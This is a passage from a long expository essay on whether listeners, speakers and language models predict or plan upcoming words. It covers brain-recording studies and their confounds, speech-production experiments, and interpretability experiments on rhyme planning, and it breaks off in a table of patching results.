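One might hope to get a better model of the reader by adjusting a language model until its surprisal matches reading times. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* argues that a match on its own would mean nothing, because some probability distribution will fit any pattern of difficulty whatever. Let $d(w)$ be how long a reader takes over each possible next word $w$, in any suitable unit. Define

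$$q(w) = \frac{e^{-d(w)}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the sum of $e^{-d(w)}$ over all words, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $d(w) = -\ln q(w) - \ln Z$. Difficulty is now exactly surprisal plus a constant for that context, and this would be so even if reading speed depended only on the colour of a word's first letter. To claim that prediction explains reading times, one needs an independent reason to think that $q$ is what readers expect. An ordinary language model passes this test to some degree, since its probabilities come from text and not from reading times. The changes that Oh and Linzen recommend would pass too if they copied limits on human memory that psychologists had measured separately.

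### Looking for a word in the brain before it arrives

Even a perfect fit with reading times would not show that readers predict words. A surprising word slows the reader down and produces a larger brain response about 400 milliseconds after it begins. Because both effects come after the word appears, they might occur because the reader expected something else or because the word is harder to fit into the sentence. Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* that surprisal began as a measure of how hard a word is to fit in. A trace of the word in the brain before the person hears it would be much better evidence of prediction.

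Goldstein and colleagues looked for such a trace in nine people with epilepsy, who had a total of 1,339 electrodes on the surface of their brains. The patients listened to the same podcast with no instruction to predict. The researchers used an encoding model, which estimates brain activity from the word a person hears.

This starts from a word vector, a list of numbers that stands for a word. Words that people use in similar ways, such as "cat" and "dog", have similar lists. The researchers relied first on GloVe, an older system that gives every word one fixed vector whatever the context. For one electrode at one moment, say 200 milliseconds after each word begins, the model is

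$$\hat{y} = b_0 + b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2 + \cdots + b_{50} x_{50},$$

where $x_1$ to $x_{50}$ are the numbers in the word's vector and $\hat{y}$ is the estimated activity. A regression chooses the weights $b$ that work best on most of the podcast. The researchers then apply the formula to words it hasn't seen and calculate the correlation between the estimated and the actual activity. If this is reliably above zero, the activity at that moment contains some information connected with the word. They repeat the whole procedure at intervals of 25 milliseconds, including moments before the word begins.

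The fit was best 150 to 200 milliseconds after a word began, but it was above chance up to 800 milliseconds before, which is roughly two words early at the podcast's pace of about 170 words a minute. With vectors from GPT-2, the fit was above chance up to four seconds before, or about eleven words. This is weaker evidence of prediction than the shorter lead, because GPT-2's vector for a word depends on all the words before it and so carries information about what the listener was hearing earlier.

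Goldstein and colleagues knew that neighbouring words are related, and tried to rule this out as the explanation:

- They replaced the GloVe vectors with random numbers, a fixed set for each word, so that related words no longer had similar vectors.
- With these random vectors, they also removed repeated pairs of neighbouring words.
- They subtracted the previous word's information from each GloVe vector.
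- They showed that the previous and the upcoming word's vectors together fitted the activity better than the previous word's alone.

The activity before a word still carried information about it each time.

Goldstein and his co-authors also looked at words that GPT-2 got wrong. After "our story begins deep in the", GPT-2's best guess was "ocean", but the speaker said "rainforest". In such cases, the vector of the wrong guess fitted brain activity before the speaker said the word, and the vector of the actual word fitted it afterwards. They concluded that the brain constantly predicts the next word during natural listening, as GPT-2 does.

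### How neighbouring words can imitate a prediction

An analysis of brain activity can appear to show prediction even if the listener's brain only responds to the word that is playing. In a detective story, "Holmes" often comes straight after "Sherlock". A regression given the vector for "Holmes" can therefore estimate brain activity from half a second earlier, by learning how the brain responds to "Sherlock".

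The size of this effect is easy to calculate in the simplest case, with one number $x$ per word and a brain whose activity $y$ depends only on the current word. Calling the upcoming word 0 and the one before it −1,

$$\rho(x_0, y_{-1}) = \rho(x_0, x_{-1}) \times \rho(x_{-1}, y_{-1}),$$

where $\rho$ is a correlation. If neighbouring words have a correlation of 0.3 and each word has one of 0.15 with the activity it causes, the upcoming word will have a correlation of 0.045 with activity that occurred before anyone heard it. The 0.3 is invented, but 0.15 is realistic for recordings made outside the skull, and next to 0.15 a correlation of 0.045 is not negligible.

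Schönmann and colleagues tested whether this happens with real speech. They started with magnetic recordings of brain activity from three people who had each listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes. They found both results that researchers had taken as hallmarks of prediction. A word's vector fitted brain activity before the word began, and the fit was better for words that a larger version of GPT-2 had guessed correctly. This advantage was 17%, 25% and 46% for the three listeners.

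They then repeated the analysis, replacing the brain data first with the vector of whichever word was playing at each moment, and then with the sound itself, measured as its strength in eight frequency bands and its overall loudness. Both hallmarks appeared again, even though a sound recording cannot predict the next word. The second hallmark has much the same source as the first. A word is predictable when it is closely related to the words before it, and that relation also makes it easier for the regression to work backwards from the word to what came before.

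The controls from the original experiment didn't remove the effect. Deleting repeated pairs still leaves "the dog", "a dog" and "his dog", which are different pairs, and a regression can learn from them that "dog" tends to follow something short and quiet. Schönmann and colleagues also used a more general form of the subtraction, removing from each vector everything a linear formula could predict from the previous vector. After that, a regression could no longer reconstruct earlier vectors from later ones, but it could still reconstruct the sound of earlier words. The altered vector for "Holmes" still identifies the word, so a regression can learn what sort of sound tends to come before it. The same happened with the podcast that Goldstein's group had used.

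The control that combined the previous and upcoming words has a similar gap. In "Statue of Liberty", "of" alone doesn't suggest that "Statue" came before it, but adding "Liberty" does, so the later word could help even if nobody predicted it. The test with wrong guesses may have the same problem. GPT-2 predicted "ocean" from "deep in the", so the vector for "ocean" is probably related to the words the listener was hearing at the time.

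In a second set of recordings, from 27 people who listened to computer-generated speech, the advantage for predictable words appeared in neither the brain activity nor the sound. That is what one would expect if the sound were responsible for the advantage. But these recordings also provided less than a tenth as much data per person, and the measurements of the sound were poorer.

Schönmann and colleagues don't deny that people predict. They suggest that a closer fit to brain activity than to the speech itself might still indicate prediction. Their magnetic recordings didn't show this, but electrodes on the brain might, because they give a cleaner signal.

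Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2024), in *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, tried another test on both kinds of recording. If the brain activates the next word early, then adding that word's vector to the current one should improve the fit. It made no improvement, even for the very next word, although an earlier study that measured blood flow in the brain had found one. (Jakub Szewczyk worked on both this paper and the one with Schönmann, so the two aren't fully independent.)

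Antonello (2026) calls the backward route a "mirage" in *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, a commentary on the Schönmann paper. He notes that encoding results are correlations and asks for experiments that intervene on the process instead.

### Why language models fit brain data at all

Researchers have also used brain activity during and after words to argue that people predict them. Vectors from language models fit this activity better than earlier kinds of word vector, and the models that predict text best tend to fit it best. One explanation is that brains, like language models, predict upcoming words.

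Antonello and Huth (2024) propose a more modest explanation in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* Five people listened to about five hours of stories while a scanner measured blood flow in their brains. The researchers fitted this activity with 97 sets of vectors from sources including language models, translation programs and systems that label parts of speech. Sets that were better for predicting the next word also tended to fit the brain activity better, with a correlation of 0.847.

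But they then scored each set on how useful it was for reconstructing all the other sets. They reduced each one to 20 numbers per word, so that large sets had no advantage, and compared them in a sort of tournament. This general usefulness was also strongly correlated with fit to the brain. Usefulness for reconstructing the internal states of a program that translates English into German was strongly correlated with it too, though the listeners were presumably not translating the stories into German. Antonello and Huth suggest that next-word prediction is one of several ways to discover features of language, such as topic and part of speech, and that any system with good features will resemble a brain that uses them.

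Their second argument is based on the series of layers in which a language model processes text. The late layers are the best for predicting the next word, so if prediction explained the resemblance between models and brains, those layers should fit the brain best. But in nearly every part of the cortex, the middle layers fit better than the late ones. This may be because the brain predicts meanings instead of exact words, and the middle layers are closer to meanings. Anyone who accepts that explanation, however, has to give up the claim that the brain does what the model's training rewards.

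### What listeners predict, and when

Some evidence suggests that people also predict more selectively. *Prediction, syntax and semantic grounding in the brain and large language models* describes the semantic readiness potential, a signal that appears before a word begins. In earlier experiments by Grisoni and co-workers, it occurred only when the context strongly narrowed down what was coming, as in the umbrella example. A language model, by contrast, computes a full probability distribution at every position, even when the context barely narrows down the next word.

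A 2026 study in *Nature Neuroscience* by Nai Ding and colleagues suggests that grammar also affects when people predict. In recordings of the brain's magnetic fields, the response to surprising items was stronger in the middle of a phrase than just after a boundary between phrases. In "The old fisherman mended his net. Rain", a listener would predict much more at "fisherman" than at "Rain". In an interview for IBM's *Why the human brain may hold the key to cheaper, smarter AI*, Ding attributes this to the limits of working memory. In this account, the brain compresses the words of a phrase or sentence into a single summary when it ends, and the effort this takes delays predicting the next word. ESI (2026), a Frankfurt research institute that took part, concludes that the brain makes predictions based on structure and isn't a next-word-prediction machine.

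The rhetoric scholar Randy Harris offered IBM a simpler explanation, that people are more open about what might come next once a phrase is over. This seems right about "Rain", which hardly anyone could have guessed. It doesn't by itself explain why a surprising word would produce a weaker response there, unless being open means having few expectations that a word could violate. In that case, Harris and Ding agree that prediction lapses but differ over whether compression is the reason.

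Nair and Phillips think that even accurate probabilities can't settle such questions. They use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the steps it takes to solve it, and the physical machinery that carries out those steps. Word probabilities can describe the problem a listener faces without describing the steps the listener takes to solve it.

One of their examples concerns who did what to whom. The verb "arrested" is likely after "the burglar whom the policeman" but not after "the policeman whom the burglar", although the words are the same. In research that Nair and Phillips cite, people's predictions of the verb took account of these roles only after a delay. A model's probability for "arrested" is one number with no timing, so it can't describe an expectation that changes while the listener waits. They add that such probabilities mix real expectation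 with mere association, as between policemen and arrests, and don't account well for how much harder some sentence structures are than others.

Nair and Phillips compare today's enthusiasm with a 1960s theory that also tried to explain the difficulty of a sentence with one general measure, the number of grammatical transformations it contained. That theory is now a cautionary tale, though some of its findings lasted. Nair and Phillips don't reject prediction, but they favour models that spell out the steps, including one built on predictive coding that fits reading times about as well as language models of similar size.

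These experiments all study how people understand words that someone else has chosen. Even in the guessing games, a participant who types "umbrella" is guessing how someone else's sentence continues, not saying that she took one. A listener has to guess the next word because the speaker chooses it, but the speaker can often decide what to say without predicting it. Even if listeners predicted every word, that wouldn't show how they turn their own thoughts into sentences.

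## Experiments on speakers: whether speech is planned before it is uttered

Somebody who says "Could you pass the salt?" seems to have wanted the salt before she spoke. Most psychologists who study speech agree that talking starts from something to say. They disagree about how much of the sentence the speaker has ready before starting, and some doubt that a definite thought always comes first. A transcript can't settle this, because the chain rule of probability implies that choosing one word at a time at random, with the right probabilities, could produce the same text. Researchers therefore study slips of the tongue, how long people take to start talking, and the brain activity that precedes a spoken word.

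### From an idea to sounds

The standard account is a model that the Dutch psychologist Willem Levelt set out in *Speaking* (1989) and summarised ten years later in *Producing spoken language* (1999). Suppose Ann sees Ben's dog on the kitchen table and says, "Your dog is eating the cake." In Levelt's model, she goes through these steps:

1. She forms a message, which is what she wants Ben to know, shaped by what he knows already. It contains no words yet, only concepts that her language has words for.
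2. She selects words that fit the concepts and builds a sentence from them. At this point each word has a meaning and a grammar but no sound. "Eat", for example, comes with a place for the eater and a place for the food.
3. She retrieves the sounds of the words and divides them into syllables. The division depends on the neighbouring words, so "comprehend it" comes out as "com-pre-hen-dit".
4. She turns the syllables into movements of the tongue, lips and larynx, mostly from a store of practised ones, and carries them out.
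5. She monitors both her inner speech and what she says aloud, using the same system with which she understands other people, and corrects herself if something has gone wrong.

According to Levelt, these steps overlap, so Ann may be saying "your dog" while she is still choosing "cake". The model requires only that each part of the message exist before the words that express it.

Some speech errors support the idea that speakers choose a word and find its sound in separate steps. People who mean "chair" sometimes say "couch" and pronounce it perfectly, or they say "bear", which sounds like "chair" but is unrelated in meaning. If speakers chose the word and found its sound in one step, their errors wouldn't divide so cleanly into these two types, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Similarly, an Italian who has the word for "pen" on the tip of the tongue can't recall its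 sound but usually still knows that it is feminine.

Levelt's *The ability to speak* (1995) says that researchers know less about how people form messages than about any other step in speaking. It describes talking as a way of acting, which succeeds when the listener can recognise the speaker's communicative intention. This is close to Grice's account of meaning.

People usually describe a simple branching diagram in a particular order. Imagine a star with a line up to a triangle. To the left of the triangle is a square, and to the right is a circle with a diamond beyond it. Speakers who start at the star usually take the short branch first. They mention the square, say something like "back to the triangle", and go on to the circle and the diamond. While talking about the square, they have to remember that they still need to describe the other branch. They are following a small plan that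 spans several sentences, although they may not have chosen the words of any of them in advance.

### Slips that contain later words

A speaker who means to say "put the plate on the table" may say "put the table on the plate". "Table" comes out three words early, so something about the table must already have been active in the speaker's mind. The usual explanation is that she had chosen both nouns and swapped them. But she might have had only the ideas of a plate and a table, found the word for the wrong one first, and then found the word for the other when she needed a second noun.

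Exchanges of sounds show that speakers can retrieve the sound of a later word, and not only its meaning, before they reach it. Krasa, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Premotor cortex uses a compositional neural geometry to plan words*, mention the slip "blushing crow" for "crushing blow". To begin with "bl", the speaker must already have retrieved the sound of "blow".

In the 1970s, the psychologist Merrill Garrett found that when speakers accidentally swap two words, the words usually belong to the same part of speech and often to different phrases, while swapped sounds usually come from words close together. This suggests that people choose words further ahead than they work out how to pronounce them, as Levelt's model predicts.

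The linguist Victoria Fromkin recorded a speaker who meant "an eating marathon" and said "a meeting arathon". The "m" moved to the start of "eating", and the article changed from "an" to "a" to fit it. The speaker evidently chose "a" only after settling the sounds of the next word, even though she said the article first. Ann likewise chose her apple before saying "an".

Slips show that speakers sometimes have later words ready, but not how often or how far ahead. Slips are rare, roughly one in every thousand words according to the encyclopedia, and early collections included only those that listeners noticed and wrote down. Researchers later learned to provoke slips in the laboratory.

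### Saying the answer to a sum

The time people take to start talking is a more systematic measure. If a difficult word at the end of a sentence makes people start later, they were probably working on that word before they began. Linda Wheeldon and Aditi Lahiri found no such delay in 1997, when they asked Dutch speakers to answer questions as quickly as possible. Only the first word, together with any small words attached to it in pronunciation, affected the starting time. Wheeldon and Lahiri proposed that speakers normally start as soon as that first piece is ready.

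Ferreira and Swets (2002), in *How Incremental Is Language Production*, tested this with arithmetic. They showed 96 students sums such as 21 + 22. A third said only the answer, a third said "Forty-three is the answer", and a third said "The answer is forty-three". The last group could calculate during the nearly half a second it took to say "The answer is". If people start speaking as soon as they have a first word, this group should have started almost at once, whatever the sum.

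On sums without carrying, all three groups took about 2.3 seconds to start speaking, and their averages differed by less than 0.03 seconds. Harder tens and harder ones in the sum each delayed the start, to the same extent in every group. The students who began with "the answer is" spent about as long on those words whether the sum was easy or hard, so they had worked out the whole answer before they said "the".

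In a second experiment, a bar shrank on the screen and a loud beep sounded if the student hadn't started after two to four seconds. The problem now stayed on the screen while the student talked, and everyone had to use the form "The answer is forty-three". (Four students in a pilot test could use any sentence they liked, and could have gained time with "I think the answer to that one is". They said "The answer is" on all 448 problems.)

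With the deadline, students started speaking after an average of 0.63 seconds on the same kind of sum and were still right 96% of the time. Making the tens digits harder to add no longer delayed the start, and making the ones digits harder to add delayed it by only 26 milliseconds, from 621 to 647. The students also took longer to say "the answer is" when either part of the sum was harder, so they were calculating while they talked.

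Ferreira and Swets conclude that people strategically control how much they plan. The 26 milliseconds are evidence that students had begun to work on the end of the sentence before they spoke, though they may not have finished. Students under the deadline took about a second less in total, including the time they spent talking, and made no more mistakes, so the students without a deadline could have saved time by calculating as they talked, but they preferred to wait.

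However, answering a sum is unlike most speech, because the experimenters had already supplied most of the sentence and only the number remained open. These students may have been waiting until they knew the answer, rather than until they had the words. Someone who sees a dog eating a cake knows what to say at once, and may start talking with much of the wording still undecided.

### Neurons that are active before a word

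Surgeons sometimes keep patients awake while implanting a stimulator deep in the brain. In *Single-neuronal elements of speech production in humans*, Khanna, Muñoz and colleagues (2024) recorded 272 neurons in the left prefrontal cortex of five patients during such operations. The patients said 4,263 words in total, and had to come up with the words themselves instead of repeating words they had just heard.

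In the half-second before a word, the activity of 127 of the neurons was related to the sounds in it. Given one word that contained a certain type of sound and one that didn't, a program trained on this activity could pick the one that did about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Prefixes and suffixes were easiest to detect about 405 milliseconds before the word, individual sounds at 195 milliseconds, and syllables at 70. This order fits Levelt's steps, although Khanna and colleagues call their support for such a sequence tentative.

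The main problem with the evidence from listeners was that neighbouring words are related. Khanna and colleagues partly addressed this by leaving out words that came after a word containing the sound they were looking for, and accuracy fell only to 72%. Three patients also listened to words, and mostly different neurons responded to the sounds when they did. The neurons that were informative during listening did not help predict what a patient was about to say. This counts against the view that people speak by running their predictions as listeners and saying the result, though it covers only sounds and one small area of the brain.

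The podcast in the listening experiments ran at 170 words a minute, and at that pace 405 milliseconds is enough time for little more than one word. The study therefore shows how the brain prepares a word, but not whether it has planned the sentence. Khanna and colleagues didn't test how people retrieve meanings or arrange words into sentences.

Krasa and colleagues studied how many words ahead two people planned their speech. ALS, a disease of the nerves that control movement, had badly impaired their speech. In one task, a participant heard the words "clouds", "vanish" and "abruptly" in some order, waited for a signal and then tried to say them. During the wait, activity at 23 of 128 electrodes over the premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements, differed depending on which word came first. Activity at only four electrodes differed with the second word, and at none with the third.

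Activity limited to the next word in one part of the brain could mean that people plan one word at a time, but it is also compatible with a longer plan elsewhere. The participant had just heard all three words and knew the third, and Krasa and colleagues suggest that other regions hold the longer plan. They also warn that slow, effortful speech may have made their participants prepare each word separately.

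### Thinking without words

Levelt's model requires that people can have a thought before they have the words for it. The strongest evidence that people can think without words comes from aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage, usually a stroke. Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson reviewed this evidence in their 2024 *Nature* article *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*. Some people who can hardly speak or understand a sentence can still do arithmetic, solve logic puzzles, work out what caused an event and judge what someone else believes.

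In a 2005 study by Rosemary Varley and colleagues, three men with severe aphasia had trouble with sentences like "The man chased the lion", in which only word order shows who did what. Yet they could tell 59 − 13 from 13 − 59 and solve problems with brackets. This fits with scans of healthy people, in which the brain regions that respond to sentences respond little or not at all during arithmetic.

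One objection is that these men had used language for decades before their strokes. People might need language to learn to think in certain ways, even if they can still think in those ways after losing it. Deaf children who get access to a sign language late, for instance, tend to be late in understanding that other people can have false beliefs. Fedorenko and her co-authors can grant much of this, since they accept that language is a powerful way of passing on knowledge. They claim that adults don't need to use language while they think.

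Critics can also point out that a person who fails a language test may still have some inner speech, and that some kinds of thinking are impaired. Gary Lupyan and Daniel Mirman reported in 2013 that people with aphasia had more trouble picking out things that share a single feature, such as being green, than things that share many, such as farm animals. This might mean that words help people keep one feature in mind. But strokes often damage several abilities at once, so a lost ability is weaker evidence than a preserved one. A man who can still do sums after losing nearly all his language is probably not doing them in language, but if he can't do them, the stroke may have damaged two separate abilities.

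The aphasia cases show that Levelt's wordless message is possible. They don't show that healthy speakers form one before every sentence, since people who can think without words may still work out much of what they think by talking.

### Words that compete to be said

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued for something like this in *Consciousness Explained* (1991). He contrasted his view with Levelt's model and objected to the idea of a central author in the mind who decides on a meaning and hands it over to be put into words. In his account, many words and phrases compete to be said while the speaker has only a rough aim. The competition can change that aim, and the speaker may find out exactly what she meant when one candidate wins.

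Suppose a stranger pushes in front of Ann at the bus stop, and she wants to say something cutting. "Some people have no manners" and "Is there a fire?" both come to mind. She would be accusing him of rudeness with the first and mocking his hurry with the second. She may not have had either complaint in mind until she thought of the words.

Ferreira and Swets describe an experiment by Kathryn Bock in which the availability of a word changed the form of a sentence. People who had just seen the word "worship" and then saw a picture of lightning striking a church were likely to use the passive, "The church is being struck by lightning". The word "church" was more available than usual, so they said it first, which led to the passive. Many defenders of Levelt's model accept that words can influence a sentence's form in this way. Dennett's bolder claim would require words to influence what the speaker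 means.

In *Speakers' acceptance of Real-Time Speech Exchange indicates that we use auditory feedback* (2014), Lind, Hall and colleagues tried to test that claim by changing what speakers heard themselves say. They had set out the theory a month earlier in *Auditory feedback of one's own voice is used for high-level semantic monitoring* (2014). A speaker who knows in advance what she means should notice when her headphones play a different word, but one who learns what she meant partly by listening might accept that word as her own.

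The final analysis included 78 Swedish speakers, who saw colour words printed in various colours and had to name the colour of the print. They heard their own voices through a headset that blocked most outside sound. On four of 250 trials, the equipment muted the word they said and played a recording of the same person saying another word. Someone who said "grå" (grey) heard herself say "grön" (green), or the reverse. Then the question "What did you say?" appeared on the screen.

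When the recording began within 5 to 20 milliseconds of the speaker's own word, participants did not notice about two thirds of the swaps, even when vague confusion counted as noticing. In 85% of all the unnoticed swaps, participants treated the inserted word as something they had said. Some answered the question with the word they had heard. Others corrected themselves, saying something like "I mean grey".

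These corrections matter because somebody who says "I mean grey" believes that she said "green" but does not believe that she meant to say it. She thinks she made a slip, as we would expect if Levelt's monitoring step received false information. Lind and colleagues could reply that she was comparing the word with the right answer in the colour test, which she could remember from the screen, and not with an intended message. If so, the test gave her a standard of correctness that ordinary conversation often lacks, and the experiment can't show what she would do without one.

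Sophie Meekings and colleagues criticised the study in a 2015 commentary, *Do We Know What We're Saying?*, which stresses the roles of attention and sensory information. Both were unusual in this experiment. The participants were concentrating on a fast colour test, not on their own voices. The headset blocked much of the normal sound of speech, and the two Swedish words feel similar in the mouth because they start with the same consonants. Since the word in her ears was clear and her other evidence was poor, a speaker might reasonably trust what she heard, even if she had clearly planned a different word.

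Lind's group had argued that the other evidence was strong, because participants could still feel their mouths move and hear their voices through the bones of the skull, and they almost never made mistakes on the test. The group defended its interpretation in *Auditory feedback is used for self comprehension* (2015). According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rely on What They Hear to Know What They're Saying*, Lind expected a larger effect in everyday conversation, where more than one word would often make sense. The published experiment covered only single colour words.

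The result is good evidence that people partly infer what they have just said, but much weaker evidence that they had nothing definite in mind before they said it.

### Reasons that people get wrong

People who feel sure they knew what they were going to say are relying on introspection, which can be wrong about causes. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected examples in their 1977 paper *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one, shoppers compared four pairs of stockings laid out in a row and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but 40% of shoppers chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had influenced them when asked.

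In another of their experiments, students memorised pairs of words and later had to name a detergent. Some had learned the pair "ocean" and "moon". Learning related pairs like this one roughly doubled how often students gave the expected answer, in this case "Tide". When asked why they gave that answer, they hardly ever mentioned the word pairs. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

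Associations between words can therefore affect what a person says without her knowing, which resembles the popular picture of a language model. But a student who was wrong about why she said "Tide" still knew that she was naming a detergent, and did name one. Nisbett and Wilson distinguished people's poor knowledge of the causes of their behaviour from their better knowledge of other things, including their plans. Their findings are a reason to distrust a speaker's explanation of her words, and to prefer starting times and brain recordings to her memory of planning them.

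### How much people plan in different kinds of speech

People plan the most when they answer carefully. When they have time and the answer can be right or wrong, they may work out everything that matters before they start speaking, as Ferreira and Swets's students did without a deadline. With a deadline, similar students started speaking with only part of the work done. Wheeldon and Lahiri also found that when speakers had time to prepare, the complexity of the whole utterance, not just its first piece, affected when they started.

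Speakers usually plan less than this in ordinary conversation. Kempen and Hoenkamp (1982), in *Incremental sentence generation*, describe speakers who start with only a fragment of an idea and refine the rest as they go. Eye-tracking experiments reported in *Processes of incremental message planning during conversation* found that speakers could add new content to a phrase after they had begun to say it. In a similar example from the encyclopedia, someone describing a picture of bees stinging a man looks at the man for about a second before saying "A man", and then at the bees while saying "is stung by". People also hesitate, or say "um", about once every twenty words, often because they haven't prepared what comes next.

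According to the encyclopedia, the consensus is that people rarely if ever plan entire utterances in detail before they speak. Researchers agree that a fluent speaker must at least have selected the first content word and found its first sound before starting. They still disagree about how much more speakers usually have ready, and Lee, Brown-Schmidt and Watson (2013), in *Ways of looking ahead*, note that the amount varies with the context.

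The evidence therefore suggests that speakers plan the next word in more detail than the next phrase, and that their plan for the next sentence may be only a topic or an aim. This is compatible with Dennett's account of remarks that people make up as they go. His account fits less well with careful answers, where speakers settle the content first, and a competition between words can't explain how a man with almost no words does subtraction.

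Even Dennett's account gives little support to the claim that people speak by predicting the next word. The phrases that compete in his account can be several words long, and they compete to fulfil an aim the speaker already has, however vague. Before she spoke, Ann at the bus stop knew that she would insult the man in front of her, though she didn't know which insult she would use.

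## Experiments inside language models: planning and inner states

Researchers can stop a language model halfway through a sentence, replace a word it has planned but not yet written, and see how the rest comes out. They can do this thousands of times, whereas nobody can do it even once with a human speaker. Everything the model computes exists as numbers in a computer's memory, and anyone with the weights can read or overwrite those numbers while the model runs.

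### Reading a state and changing it

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that the model computes at each token and revises from layer to layer. For example, researchers can use a probe to test whether a model that has just finished the first line of a couplet already has information about how the second will end. They collect the hidden states from a thousand line breaks, record the word the model later wrote at the end of each second line, and train the probe to predict that word from the hidden states. If the probe does well on new couplets, the hidden states contained the information.

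Probes rely on much the same logic as studies of brain recordings and share their weakness. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could easily predict the model's output several numbers ahead, but the task requires no planning. Probes can also pick up information that a model never uses.

To find out whether a state does anything, researchers have to change it and see whether the output changes. One way is steering, which adds something to the hidden state. To steer a poem from a rhyme with "sick" towards a rhyme with "pain", they can use the average hidden states from many lines of each kind:

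$$h' = h + m\,(\bar{h}_{\text{pain}} - \bar{h}_{\text{sick}})$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state at one position, the barred terms are the two averages, and $m$ sets the strength. Activation patching instead replaces the hidden state with one from a different text, and ablation suppresses part of a state.

A large enough disturbance will change any model's output, so these experiments need controls. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, patched in the hidden state from a line with a different rhyme, and the model often switched to that rhyme. When they patched in zeros, or the state from a sentence about the weather, it almost never did. They also note that, despite such controls, inserted information may affect the output even if the model wouldn't have used its own version of that information.

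### A rhyme chosen before the line

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model could produce this line by writing plausible words and choosing a rhyme only when it reached the last one, or by choosing "rabbit" first and writing a line that leads to it.

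The researchers had trained a second network to break Haiku's activity into features, components that are each active for one recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words before the ending changed too, since "like a starving" fits "rabbit" but not "habit".

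They also inserted words that didn't rhyme. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", Haiku normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with "green" inserted, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". Across 25 poems, it ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time.

The features for "rabbit" and "habit" show that a model can have several endings ready before sampling determines which one it writes. The researchers found such features in only about half the poems they looked at, perhaps because their tools missed some, or because Haiku doesn't always plan. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) add in *What's the Plan?* that the evidence was a few persuasive examples from a model whose weights are secret, so outsiders couldn't repeat the experiment.

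Researchers now divide this kind of planning into two parts. In forward planning, a state early in the text represents a goal word and causes the model to produce it later. In backward planning, the same state also shapes the words in between so that they lead up to the goal. Hanna and Ameisen illustrate the difference with "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent "Austin" when it reaches "Texas", and removing that state may stop it from writing "Austin". This would be only forward planning, because the model would have written "is" whatever the capital was called.

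Pre-caching is weaker than either of these, because it need not involve a goal word. Wu, Morris and Levine looked for it and found little when small models processed ordinary text.

### How far other models plan

The simplest test resembles Ann's choice between an apple and a pear. Hanna and Ameisen gave models unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because the word after it will be "accountant". They tested five sizes of Qwen-3, a family of Alibaba models whose weights anyone can download. The largest, with 14 billion weights, chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. The two smallest always wrote "a", which is much more common in English.

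In the larger models, features for "accountant" were active before the models wrote the article. When the researchers set those features to zero, the models became less likely to write "an". When they multiplied the features by five in cases where a model had got the article wrong, it got it right much more often. Neither change had much effect on sentences that needed "a", presumably because the models favour "a" even without a plan.

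Hanna and Ameisen found similar results for "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", which should continue with "is 1". This helps answer a sceptic who says that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word, because "is 1" is hardly a set phrase and its verb depends on the answer to a subtraction. So these models plan backward, though only over a word or so. Fromkin's speaker, who said "a meeting arathon", had likewise chosen "meeting" before "a".

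The 2026 papers disagree about couplets, which require planning over a whole line. Hanna and Ameisen steered Qwen-3 towards a new rhyme at the end of the first line. The largest model then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with 60% for normal rhymes without steering, so there was some forward planning. To test for backward planning, in which the model chooses earlier words to fit the coming rhyme, they removed the last word from both the steered and the original lines and had the steered model finish them. It produced the new rhyme equally often in both cases, so the wording of the steered lines suited that rhyme no better than the wording of the originals.

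Tracing the computation showed that Qwen-3 usually starts the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, it uses the first line to find the rhyme sound. The larger models sometimes prepare a short phrase in advance, such as "in the night", but rarely anything longer.

Maar and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion after testing 23 models with 1 to 32 billion weights, including Qwen-3 and models from Google and Meta. In one example, the first line ended in "brick", and the model continued "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When the researchers steered it towards "pain", it wrote "enduring sun and rain" instead. Except in the weakest models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the models rhymed without steering.

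Maar and colleagues tested for backward planning by deleting the first line and the last word of the second, then having the model fill in the missing word. The remaining text, "And stood for years, enduring every", gives no sign that the word should rhyme. Yet all 23 models supplied a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, and when the line had been written under steering toward a new rhyme, they supplied that rhyme at similar rates. Steering at the end of a question also changed the article in the answer, for instance from "an" to "a" when "heart" replaced "eye". Maar and colleagues conclude that all language models with at least a billion weights plan in this way.

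Both groups found that steering changes the middle of the line, so they disagree only over whether the new words help the model reach the rhyme. Maar and colleagues compared the steered lines with chance. Hanna and Ameisen compared them with the original lines while still steering the model towards the new rhyme, which might have led it to produce that rhyme from either beginning. A small amount of backward planning could therefore show up in the first comparison but not the second. Hanna and Ameisen's results for the larger models slightly favour such planning.

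Where researchers intervene also matters. Maar and colleagues could steer every model at the last word of the first line, but changing the state at "fright" to the state for "fear" is close to replacing the word in the poem. A model with no plan could write most of the second line and only then use the changed state to choose a rhyme for "fear". The line break is a better place to look for a plan because it has no sound of its own to rhyme with.

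Ma and Rui compared the two positions in 14 models. They patched in states from a first line with a different ending and counted how often the model switched to the new rhyme. When they replaced the states in all layers at once, the results for some of the larger models were:

| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 32 billion weights | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1, 70 billion | 75% | 2% |
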